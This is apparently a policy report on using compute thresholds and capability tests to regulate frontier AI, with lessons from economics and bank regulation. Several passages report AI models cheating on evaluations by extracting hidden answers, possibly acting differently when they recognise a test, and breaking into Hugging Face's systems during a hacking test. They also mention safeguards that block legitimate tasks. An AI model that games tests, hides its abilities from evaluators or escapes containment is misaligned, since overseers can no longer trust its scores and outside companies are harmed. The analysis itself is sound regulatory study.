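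OpenAI based its judgment on several tests. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the material had been in the model's training data. So it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also exploited two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of a hardened operating system starting with only an ordinary user's permissions.

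These results are striking, but the definition requires success against "many" critical systems, and the published examples cover only a few. OpenAI used its judgement to bridge that gap. A law with the same wording would need someone with the authority to decide how many systems count as "many".

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It then planned to release the model but limit the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers before widening access for defensive work. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI judged the remaining risk low enough for release but did not quantify it in the announcement.

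The safeguards can also produce false alarms. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that they may block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

### The executive order of June 2026

The US government has also adopted a capability threshold but has kept it secret. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that determination after consulting officials including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.

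The order's only public criterion is cyber capability, the subject of the tests. It contains no operation count, revenue figure or test score. As worded, it would not cover a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

The order sets up a voluntary scheme. Developers can ask the government whether a model is covered and, if it is, give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". They can also work with the government to choose those partners. The order places this window before release to even selected outside companies, whereas *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) places it before public release. The order states that nothing in the section establishing the scheme authorizes mandatory licensing.

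A White House official said the framework was complete by its deadline at the start of August, but The Next Web reported that both the benchmarks and the threshold were classified. The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not establish which models it covers.

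There is a good case for keeping the test questions secret, because developers could train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, which is the problem OpenAI had with ExploitBench. A list of the attacks that worry the government would also interest its adversaries. But these are much weaker reasons to hide the threshold. OpenAI's published definition of Critical is two sentences long and doesn't include a usable attack. While the threshold stays secret, outsiders cannot check whether officials apply it consistently. Forlini reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected on X to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology and called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling".

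The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also notes that dangerous models could escape review if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the problem.

Conner doubts that developers are free to decline. In the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he points out that ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. These events are good evidence that refusing could harm a developer. But we can learn little from them about the threshold, because both came weeks before the framework was due.

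### How much the score depends on the tester

In June 2026 METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored such attempts.

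| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. By comparison, counting fine-tuning as well as pre-training added at most 14% to the training compute of almost every model Heim and Koessler knew of in 2024. If a law imposed duties on models with a horizon above 40 hours, Sol would be exempt under the first treatment and covered under the other two.

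A few attempts at long tasks can make this much difference. The following results are invented, with ten attempts at each length.

| Task length | Honest successes | Honest failures | Cheats | Success rate if cheats fail | If discarded | If cheats succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 1 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 7 | 2 | 1 | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 4 | 3 | 3 | 40% | 57% | 70% |
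| 64 hours | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10% | 25% | 70% |

If cheats count as failures, the success rate falls to half at a task length between 4 and 16 hours. If the tester discards them, it falls to half between 16 and 64 hours. If they count as successes, the rate never falls to half, so the tester has to extrapolate beyond the longest task.

How a regulator should treat cheating on a capability test depends on the hazard. If the concern is AI doing long research projects unaided, the regulator should probably count cheating as failure, because the model hasn't done the work. If the concern is hacking, a model that finds a weakness in the test's software may have shown the ability the test is meant to detect.

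METR considered none of its three figures robust. It relied on other test scores and the long-term trend, rather than the time horizon, to conclude that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement.

Honest attempts to test the same model can also produce very different scores. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles whose rules the model has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra, published on the same day, using two different harnesses (the software that connects a model to a test). With the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000. With an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, it scored 99.9% at a cost of $19,000.

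The harness affected the score more than how long the model reasoned. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none. OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol, as the title of its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) indicates.

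Press reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% from the standard harness. This made the improvement look almost thirteenfold, but it is about eightfold when both models are tested on the standard harness.

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure a hazard, but hacking tests do, and they also need a harness. A legal threshold based on such a test therefore has to specify which harness to use. A regulator should use the same harness for every developer when comparing them, but the best one available when estimating how dangerous a model could become, because attackers can choose their own harness.

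Models may also recognise a test and behave differently than in ordinary use. METR observed Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, and warns that much better behaviour from a future model could be a reason for more concern, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. This makes a low score harder to interpret than a high one. Carrying out a difficult attack shows that a model is capable of it, but a model that fails may still have the ability.

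### When the test itself is dangerous

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The break-in happened while the agents were running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, so a rule triggered by public release would have applied too late.

OpenAI's own threshold for safeguards during development would not have helped either, because OpenAI had not classed any of the models involved in the breach as Critical. Astra was the first model it classed that way, and Astra wasn't involved.

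Based on later testing, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the breach. This suggests that the company had suitable protection but did not use it in the evaluation. Testers have a reason to remove safeguards, since they want to know what a model can do without them, but they then depend on the test environment to contain the model. Forlini reports that Anthropic later confirmed three similar break-ins by its own models.

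OpenAI later used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to build a simulated test with decoy targets. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but would be less so if it had identified the targets as decoys.

A duty to contain a model during testing must depend on something known before the test begins, such as compute or the results of the developer's previous model. A regulator could also base the duty on the activity itself. In October three US agencies published ten voluntary practices aimed mainly at organizations that train or evaluate AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The agencies recommend a risk assessment before each training run or evaluation, regardless of the model's earlier scores.

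Controls can also apply to the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine how developers use models internally, because a model can cause harm without being released. The companies that signed a voluntary White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls a month later, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

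Developers can test a model repeatedly during training, but they need to set the trigger below the score at which the model becomes dangerous. Suppose danger begins at a score of 70, the score rises by 5 points a month, and a full test takes a month. A developer who starts a test every two months may not learn that the model has passed 70 until three months later, when the score has risen another 15 points. The trigger would have to be at 55 to give warning in time. Changes after the test can also make its results out of date. Brundage and colleagues note that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

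### Compute first, tests second

Transformer's two-stage proposal uses compute to select models for testing and the test results to determine their duties. The Frontier Model Forum likewise accepts compute only as an initial filter.

The earlier invented example, multiplied by ten, shows the benefit of combining a compute threshold with a capability test. Of 1,000 models, 50 are hazardous, and the threshold flags 200 models, including 40 of the hazardous ones. Suppose a test then flags 90% of hazardous models and 10% of harmless ones.

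| Design | Models tested | Hazardous models caught | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 0 | 40 | 160 |
| Tests for every model | 1,000 | 45 | 95 |
| Compute, then tests | 200 | 36 | 16 |

The combined design needs a fifth as many tests as universal testing, and about 69% of the models it flags are hazardous, compared with 32% under universal testing. Both designs use the same test, but the compute filter raises the share of hazardous models among those tested from 5% to 20%. The higher share of correct flags matters most when the duties are heavy, as they would be under proposals to slow development at a set capability level.

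Testing the other 800 models would catch 9 more hazardous ones and flag 79 more harmless ones. Catching each additional hazardous model would take about 89 tests, compared with fewer than 6 in the group above the compute threshold.

The sequence would not have prevented a breach like the one at Hugging Face unless crossing the compute threshold also required the developer to contain the model during testing. The first stage therefore has to impose some duties.

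### What the first filter misses

In this example, 10 of the 50 hazardous models fall below the compute threshold, so nobody tests them. Even a perfect test would catch only the other 40. The Forum acknowledges such misses, and better training methods and distillation make them more likely.

The combined design also makes the filter's misses hard to detect. Regulators discover false alarms when they test the flagged models, but they discover misses only if something goes wrong. A filter could go years without a known miss only because nobody had tested the models below its threshold.

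Random checks would address this. If the regulator tested 40 (5%) of the 800 unflagged models, it would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of the 10 hazardous ones. Over five similar years, the chance would rise to about 92%. Forty tests a year would be too few to catch most hazardous small models, but they could reveal that the filter was missing them.

Lawmakers could also widen the first stage. The company-wide rules that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose could let a regulator test a covered company's small models as well as its largest. The performance-based definition that Brundage and colleagues use could cover a distilled model from a developer of any size if the model performed well enough on general tests. Neither approach would reliably cover a specialized biological tool from a small laboratory.

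The June executive order has no compute filter, but its first stage depends on developers approaching the government. A company that never does so may never have its model tested, and the secret threshold makes it harder for a company to know whether it should approach. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", which helps developers who are already in contact with the government.

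Defenders of a compute filter can reply that regulators can learn what to look for by studying the largest models. Once one of these models displays a dangerous ability, officials can design a short test for that ability and require it of much smaller models, without fully evaluating each one. This works if the ability appears in large general-purpose models first. MegaSyn, the drug-discovery tool that produced candidate chemical weapons in under six hours, suggests that dangerous abilities may not appear there first.

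## How firms respond to a threshold

A filter based on compute or test scores misses some hazardous models even if developers don't change their behaviour in response to it. Once crossing a threshold brings duties, developers also have a reason to stay below it, which may make the proxy less accurate even if training methods don't improve. Economists have studied such responses since the 1970s, and labour law and banking provide evidence of how large they can be.

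### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation. Of the several ways to measure money, each country tended to pick the one that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. That year the British economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He describes this as a throwaway joke based on limited observation in a later account, which a central-banking blog reproduces as *Goodhart's law* (2018). He writes that the oil shock could explain part of the breakdown, but that the relationship seemed to fail worst for whichever measure a country had chosen as its target.

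Some of that could be luck. If officials pick the measure with the best record out of several, part of that record is probably chance, so they should expect its performance to fall more than the others' even if nobody reacts to the target. But chance alone wouldn't make the chosen measure perform worse than the rejected ones.

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas explained why people's reactions would matter. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that the relationships economists find in past data come from people's decisions, and that people decide partly according to the policies they expect. A change of policy therefore changes the relationships. One of his examples, in simplified form, is

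output = normal output + k × (inflation − expected inflation).

Sellers who see their own prices rise can't tell at once whether demand for their product has grown or all prices are rising, so unexpected inflation leads them to produce more. If each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output by 0.5%, and people expect 2% inflation, a year of 4% inflation raises output by 1%. An economist studying such years might conclude that governments can raise output by raising inflation. But if the government aims for 4% every year, people come to expect 4%, and the extra output disappears.

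Lucas notes that new technology can also change an economic relationship without anyone responding to policy. Drift, the fall in the compute needed for a given AI capability, is a change of this kind. In a single model, drift and avoidance can look alike, because a developer may use less compute than before either to save money or to stay below a threshold. Across many models, avoidance should leave a cluster just below 10^26 operations, which economists call bunching, whereas better training methods give developers no reason to stop there.

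### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, and only the last requires somebody to work against the regulator.

In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the true risk plus noise, so selecting the highest readings also selects large errors. If a supervisor inspects the ten banks with the highest measured risk, some will be there because of measurement error, and the group will probably be safer than it looks. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as apparently the easiest variant to correct for, because officials who know how noisy the proxy is can discount extreme readings. If risk and noise both follow a bell curve and vary equally, a bank that reads 4 points above the mean is, on average, only 2 points above it in true risk.

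The extremal variant occurs outside the range in which anyone has observed the relationship between the proxy and its target. Suppose officials have tested models trained with up to 10^26 operations and found that hacking ability rises slowly with compute. If they approve a training run of 10^28 operations on that basis, they are relying on a trend nobody has checked at that scale.

In the causal variant, the regulator changes the proxy without changing what made it informative. If well-managed banks tend to employ many risk officers, a supervisor might require every bank to hire more. Badly managed banks could comply without improving, and the supervisor could no longer use the number of risk officers to tell which banks were well managed.

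The adversarial variant involves people with their own aims. For example, some French employers declare 49 staff to avoid duties that begin at 50, a practice economists have studied closely.

### French firms with 49 employees

A French firm with 50 or more employees has to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee and share profits with staff, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2012) studied firms' tax returns from 1995 to 2007, mainly in manufacturing, and found far fewer firms with 50 employees than with 49.

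They also looked for missing firms well above the threshold. Firm sizes usually follow a power law, in which the number of firms with n employees is proportional to n^(−β). In their model, the duties act partly like a tax on every worker at a firm above the threshold. These firms hire fewer people, which multiplies the number of firms at each larger size by

T = τ^(−(β − 1)/(1 − θ)).

Here τ is the cost of a worker with the duties divided by the cost without them, and θ describes how quickly output grows with staff. Garicano and colleagues estimated T from the data and used it to calculate a τ of about 1.023, equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. With their usual θ of 0.8 and an assumed β of 1.8, such a tax would leave about 9% fewer firms at each size above the threshold. They estimated the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

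But firms declare their own employee counts in the tax returns. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recounted the staff from payroll records, which are hard to falsify and carry heavy fines for errors, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that declared too few employees rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees were suddenly more likely to under-report by one, firms with 51 by two, and so on. Honest mistakes would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

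False declarations also seem to have helped firms avoid works councils. The share of firms with a works council rose from about 25% to 60% when the declared workforce passed 49. Unions usually had no other public figure for a firm's headcount, and misreporting it on a tax return brought no tax penalty.

If firms can escape the duties by declaring fewer staff, the distribution of declared sizes is a poor guide to what compliance costs. Garicano and colleagues had also used payroll data and reported similar estimates, because their result depends more on the shortage of larger firms than on the spike. The two teams disagree about whether payroll headcounts taken on 31 December show a jump at 50.

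The spike therefore seems to be mostly misreporting, but some firms may also have held back their growth. IDP's *Regulation and Innovation* summarizes a study by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), which found that firms just below the threshold innovated less when demand rose. They would have had little reason to do so if every firm could grow and still declare 49 employees. In either case, workers at firms that avoided the duties still lacked the representation the law was meant to secure.

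### American banks below $10 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act, a US law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, imposes costly requirements on banks with more than $10 billion in assets. *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* (Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti, 2021) compared the growth of banks near that threshold with that of other banks, before and after the rules were announced. Banks approaching $10 billion grew more slowly, mainly by taking in deposits more slowly. They then crossed the threshold quickly by buying other banks, and chose larger and riskier ones. Of 93 banks that reached at least $8 billion before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016.

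A fixed cost can explain why banks wait below the threshold and then jump past it. Suppose the requirements start at $10 billion in assets and cost $20 million a year, and a bank earns 1% on its assets before that cost. Just below $10 billion it earns about $100 million a year, and just above it earns about $80 million. It doesn't get back to $100 million until it has $12 billion in assets, so it has a reason to wait until it can grow by more than $2 billion at once. In general, the size of the range worth skipping is the fixed cost divided by the rate of profit.

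These banks changed their actual size, not just the figure they reported. While they waited, their returns on assets fell, and the riskier acquisitions may have increased the danger the rules were supposed to contain. However, when Ballew and her co-authors allowed for permanent differences between banks, the estimated effects were about the same size but no longer statistically significant. They explain that this method makes effects much harder to detect, partly because some banks appear in the data only before or only after the announcement.

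Advisor Perspectives (2025) describes similar clustering among larger banks. In early 2025, five regional banks were within $50 billion of the $250 billion threshold, and another six were just below $100 billion. This is weaker evidence because it doesn't show how large those banks would have been without the thresholds.

### German banks that measured their own risk

Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate the probability that a borrower would default within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital a bank needed for the loan. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so a firm could have loans from two of these banks when only one bank's estimate already determined how much capital that bank needed. Behn, Haselmann and Vig compared such pairs of loans in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*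 (2021).

For the same firm in the same year, the estimates that determined capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not, which reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. But losses on these loans were similar or higher. So were the interest rates, which suggests that the banks knew how risky the loans were. If supervisors had used actual default rates, required capital for loans under the new approach would have risen by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

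The 2008 crisis surprised many lenders, but that should have affected both banks' estimates for the same firm. Estimates were also lower at banks that were short of capital, which had more to gain from a low figure.

Estimates for existing borrowers hardly changed when their loans moved to the new system, so the banks don't seem to have simply lowered their risk estimates for old loans. But by 2009 the models underestimated default rates on loans made in the year after the reform by about 0.8 percentage points more than on loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues conclude that the reform changed the banks' incentives and, through them, the performance of the models.

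In this case, the banks' measured risk fell but their actual risk did not, and they had less capital to absorb losses. They also increased lending by about 9% relative to banks that stayed under the old rules. Behn and colleagues leave open whether the benefits of that lending outweighed the danger.

A low risk rating can even create risk. Behn and colleagues cite Viral Acharya's argument that low capital charges made mortgage-backed securities so attractive to investors that the securities became important to the stability of the whole financial system.

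### When training less is self-limiting

Defenders of compute thresholds argue that developers have less reason to evade them because training with less compute produces a weaker model. The strength of this deterrent depends on how much compute the developer has to cut. The table uses the simplified scaling law with b = 0.05 and assumes that training methods become three times as efficient each year. Removable error is the part of a model's prediction error that more training could eliminate.

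| Planned compute | Cut needed to stay at 10^26 | Increase in removable error | Progress given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10^26 | 9% | 0.5% | 1 month |
| 2 × 10^26 | 50% | 3.5% | 8 months |
| 5 × 10^26 | 80% | 8% | 18 months |
| 10^27 | 90% | 12% | 25 months |

A leading developer that planned to use 10^27 operations would have to give up about two years of progress to avoid filing a report, which no company in a close race is likely to do. A developer that planned to use 1.1 × 10^26 would lose only a month, but its model would be almost as capable, and therefore almost as hazardous, as the one it had planned. We should therefore expect evasion mostly from developers just above the threshold, where it delays them least and also does the least to reduce the hazard. It should be more common if crossing the threshold leads to audits or delays than if it only requires filing a form.

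The argument also assumes that a developer can stay below the threshold only by building a weaker model, but developers can sometimes reach the same capability with less compute. Nor does the argument account for false reports. The French employers kept their staff and changed the number they declared, and a developer could train as planned and report using less compute than it did. Cloud companies' billing records are the closest equivalent to French payroll records, because a cloud company has its own reasons to keep them accurate.

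### Revenue and test scores

A company with audited accounts can't easily hide its revenue, and turning away customers is expensive. But if a developer delays sales to stay below a revenue threshold, its model would be just as attractive to a thief, though fewer people might misuse it in the meantime. Lawmakers also have to decide which affiliates to count toward a threshold. The $10 billion threshold for banks applies to the whole group, so a holding company can't avoid it by dividing its assets among several smaller banks.

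Test scores are more like the German banks' estimates. A developer often runs the tests itself, knows the consequences of a high score, and makes many choices that outsiders can't easily check. In METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the result changed substantially depending only on how cheating was scored. A developer could therefore get below a threshold by choosing a defensible scoring rule, without falsifying anything.

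Training a model to score low on a test of dangerous abilities could also make the test misleading. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that pushing a measure too far can be useless or harmful, depending on how often the measure and the goal differ greatly. If a few low-scoring models are very dangerous, stronger pressure for low scores could favour those models.

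The German study suggests a way to detect biased testing. A regulator could ask an outside tester with no stake in the result to assess the same models as the developer. Consistently lower scores from the developer would be evidence of bias, even if each score looked reasonable on its own.

OpenAI's delays to GPT-6 Astra show that a threshold can change a developer's plans in the way intended. But OpenAI wrote and interpreted its Critical threshold itself, so the delays are limited evidence of how developers would respond to a legal threshold.

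It would be harder to detect whether firms are avoiding the legal compute thresholds. Researchers could look for models clustered just below 10^25 or 10^26 operations, but developers of closed models publish too few compute figures. GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, but better training methods could explain that without any regulation. Cohere warned in 2024 that developers would focus on staying below the threshold, but this was a prediction and isn't evidence that they have done so.

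### Several indicators at once

Using several indicators makes avoidance harder if exceeding any one threshold triggers duties, but easier if a developer must exceed them all. Suppose a developer has an independent 30% chance of being able to keep each of three indicators low easily. If exceeding any threshold triggers duties, the developer must keep all three indicators low, and its chance of avoiding the duties is 2.7%. If duties apply only when it exceeds all three, keeping one indicator low is enough, and its chance rises to 66%. The FRONTIER Act takes the second approach, defining a large developer as one with high compute, revenue and spending together.

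The first form produces more false alarms. If each of the three indicators wrongly flags 10% of harmless developers, and the errors are independent, this form flags 27% of them. Adding indicators also gives companies more definitions to dispute. Many of the German banks ran more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters. Behn, Haselmann and Vig conclude in a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that simpler and more transparent rules would work better.

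### Graduated duties

Lawmakers can also replace one large step with several small ones. In the hypothetical bank example, a $20 million cost at $10 billion makes it worthwhile for a bank to skip a $2 billion range of sizes. Four steps of $5 million, spread over larger sizes, would each make it worthwhile to skip only $500 million. Banks would have less reason to delay growth or rush into a large acquisition. But protection would be weaker just above the first step, and officials would have more thresholds to police.

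Smaller steps don't remove the incentive to misreport. Capital requirements for the German banks rose gradually with estimated risk, so there was no single threshold to stay below. The banks still underestimated risk across the whole range, and the bias was harder to detect because the estimates didn't cluster at any one value. Gradual duties therefore work best when they depend on a quantity that someone other than the firm can verify.

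### Discretion below the threshold

If regulators can designate firms below a threshold, staying below it no longer guarantees an exemption. The European Commission has this power under the AI Act. The power is most useful against a developer that has kept its compute low but built a highly capable model, if officials find out about the model.

Discretion makes duties less predictable and encourages lobbying. Goodhart notes that authorities also want to show they are meeting their targets, so they may treat firms that manipulate the numbers leniently. Published criteria and written reasons for each decision would limit these problems, though developers could also plan around them.

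*How Arbitrary Thresholds Distort Financial Markets* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) criticizes size limits but accepts clear thresholds where regulators have stated their aims and tied the threshold to measurable risks.

Keeping a threshold secret is another way to stop firms from aiming just below it, and the US government has kept its cyber threshold for frontier models classified. Lucas's argument counts against secrecy, because he concluded that officials can hope to predict how people will respond to a policy only if it follows rules those people know and understand. A developer that has to guess where the threshold is might take extra precautions or avoid asking the government whether its model is covered, and officials would have little basis for predicting which.

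## The countercyclical capital buffer in banking

The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) gives bank supervisors a formula that turns a country's credit figures into a suggested capital requirement. Because the formula is public, banks can do the same calculation and see a higher requirement coming. The committee brings together bank supervisors from the large economies and wrote the Basel III rules.

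### What the buffer is for

The countercyclical capital buffer is extra equity (owners' money) that banks build up while credit is growing too fast and use to absorb losses if the boom ends in a crisis.

The Basel Committee wants the countercyclical capital buffer to keep the whole banking system lending, while other capital requirements are already meant to keep each bank solvent. In a crisis, a solvent bank close to its required minimum capital may protect itself by refusing to lend. If many banks do this at once, borrowers fail and the banks lose more.

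Supervisors express the buffer as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of €100 billion. It needs capital of 8% to meet its other requirements and 1.25% for the buffer, or €9.25 billion in all. It has €9.5 billion of capital, then loses €1 billion.

If the buffer stays in force, the bank is €750 million short and faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. If it can't raise new capital, it can close the shortfall only by shrinking its risk-weighted assets to about €92 billion, which means cutting roughly €8 billion of lending. If the supervisor releases the buffer, the requirement falls to €8 billion, and the bank has €500 million to spare.

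A higher requirement may also make loans more expensive and slow the boom. The Basel Committee welcomes this side effect but doesn't want supervisors to use the buffer to manage the economy or asset prices. Several disputes about the formula depend on whether critics accept this limit on the buffer's purpose.

### From credit figures to a capital requirement

The calculation has three steps. The first is to divide credit by GDP. Credit here means everything that households and non-financial businesses have borrowed, whether from banks, other lenders, bondholders or foreigners. It excludes government debt, which tends to fall in good times and rise in bad ones and would make swings in private borrowing harder to detect.

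The second step is to estimate the long-run trend of that ratio and subtract it from the ratio, which gives the credit-to-GDP gap. In most countries credit has grown faster than the economy for decades without constant crises, so a high ratio alone is weak evidence of a coming crisis.

The trend comes from the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard statistical method for drawing a smooth line through a series. The filter picks the line that makes this total as small as possible:

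sum of (ratio − trend)² + λ × sum of (change in the trend's slope)².

The first part penalizes the line for straying from the data, and the second penalizes it for bending. The smoothing parameter λ sets the weight of the second penalty. Economists studying ordinary business cycles with quarterly data set λ to 1,600. The Basel Committee uses 400,000 because credit cycles last about four times as long, and the appropriate value rises with the fourth power of the cycle's length (4⁴ × 1,600 is about 400,000).

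With a smoothing parameter of 400,000, the trend is nearly straight. A single change of 0.1 points per quarter in its slope adds a penalty of 0.1² × 400,000, or 4,000. A 10-point gap between the ratio and the trend adds only 100 for each quarter it lasts, so it would have to last 40 quarters to add as much as that one change in slope. A credit boom of a few years therefore shows up almost entirely in the gap rather than the trend.

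The filter is also one-sided, meaning the trend for any quarter uses only data up to that quarter. A supervisor in 2006 didn't have the figures for 2009, so a fair test of the formula can't use them to calculate the 2006 trend.

The third step turns the gap into a buffer. Below a gap of 2 percentage points the buffer is zero, and above 10 points it is 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. In between,

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / (10 − 2).

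A gap of 6 points is halfway between the limits, so the buffer is 2.5% × 4/8, or 1.25%. The table uses the Basel Committee's figures for Britain before and during the financial crisis, which the Committee dates there from the third quarter of 2007. The last column shows the buffer the formula gives for each of the Committee's gaps.

| First quarter of | Credit as % of GDP | Trend | Gap | Suggested buffer |
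|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 121.4 | 121.1 | 0.3 | 0% |
| 2005 | 127.3 | 124.3 | 3.0 | 0.31% |
| 2006 | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.31% |
| 2007 | 143.6 | 133.3 | 10.3 | 2.5% |
| 2008 | 152.5 | 139.4 | 13.1 | 2.5% |
| 2009 | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5% |

The Basel Committee chose the limits by looking at past crises. It wanted the gap to cross the lower limit at least two to three years before a crisis but not in normal times, and to cross the upper limit before major crises such as Japan's in the 1990s and America's in 2007.

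### Notice, release and reciprocity

Supervisors announce an increase up to 12 months before it takes effect, to give banks time to retain profits or sell shares. The Basel Committee recommends reviewing the buffer at least every quarter, because a late decision plus a year's notice could leave banks without the capital when they need it. In Britain the credit-to-GDP gap reached 10 points, the threshold for the full 2.5% buffer, in the third quarter of 2006. With a year's notice, that buffer would have taken effect just as the crisis began, although banks would already have been holding about 2.4% the quarter before.

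Reductions in the buffer take effect immediately. If the boom fades without a crisis, the supervisor can lower the buffer in stages. In a crisis, the Basel Committee wants supervisors to release the buffer promptly and say how long the release will last, because a bank that expects the requirement to return next year won't lend the money out. Banks may use released capital as they choose, but a supervisor can stop them from paying it to shareholders if that would be reckless.

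The gap is a poor guide to when to release the buffer. In Britain it almost doubled after the 2007 crisis began, because credit kept growing faster than GDP, and the formula would have kept the buffer at its maximum throughout. The Basel Committee looked for a better release signal and found none that worked in every crisis, so the decision is left to judgement. Bank profits sometimes rose during a crisis, and bad loans built up too slowly. The price of insurance against default tracked the 2007 crisis perfectly but could not be tested on earlier ones.

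Reciprocity stops foreign banks from undercutting a country's buffer. If only domestic banks had to hold extra capital, foreign banks could offer cheaper loans and take over the lending, and the boom would continue. The borrower's country sets the rate, and each bank's home supervisor applies it to that bank's loans there. A bank's buffer is the average of the rates in the countries where it lends, weighted by how much it lends in each.

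Suppose a bank does 60% of its lending at home, where the buffer rate is 1%; 30% in a country with a rate of 2%; and 10% in a country with no buffer. Its requirement is 0.6 × 1% + 0.3 × 2%, or 1.2%. The home supervisor can demand more for foreign loans than the host country does, but not less.

The obligation covers only the first 2.5%. If the second country raised its rate to 3%, its own banks would have to hold the full 3%, but other countries would have to require only 2.5% from theirs. A country with an unusually large boom can still set a higher rate, but it then loses some protection against undercutting.

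### How well the gap warns of a crisis

Drehmann and Tsatsaronis compared six possible warning signs in 26 countries from 1980 to 2012: the credit gap, credit growth, GDP growth, house price growth, the share of income that borrowers spend on servicing debt, and banks' reliance on less stable funding. They scored each by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the indicator was higher in a randomly chosen quarter that preceded a crisis than in one that didn't. An indicator no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

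The credit-to-GDP gap was the best single indicator between five and two years before a crisis. The cost of servicing debt did better closer to the crisis, but that leaves little time for a supervisor who gives banks a year's notice. Several other indicators also failed a test of stability because their signals reversed before the crisis.

The AUC averages over every threshold a supervisor might choose, so it doesn't give the error rate at a threshold of 2 points. The Basel Committee published the average gap before each of 24 crises, so we can count the misses. The table shows the gap in the final year before each crisis.

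| Type of crisis | Number | Gap above 10 | Gap from 2 to 10 | Gap below 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very severe | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Other domestic | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Caused by exposure abroad | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 24 | 15 | 4 | 5 |

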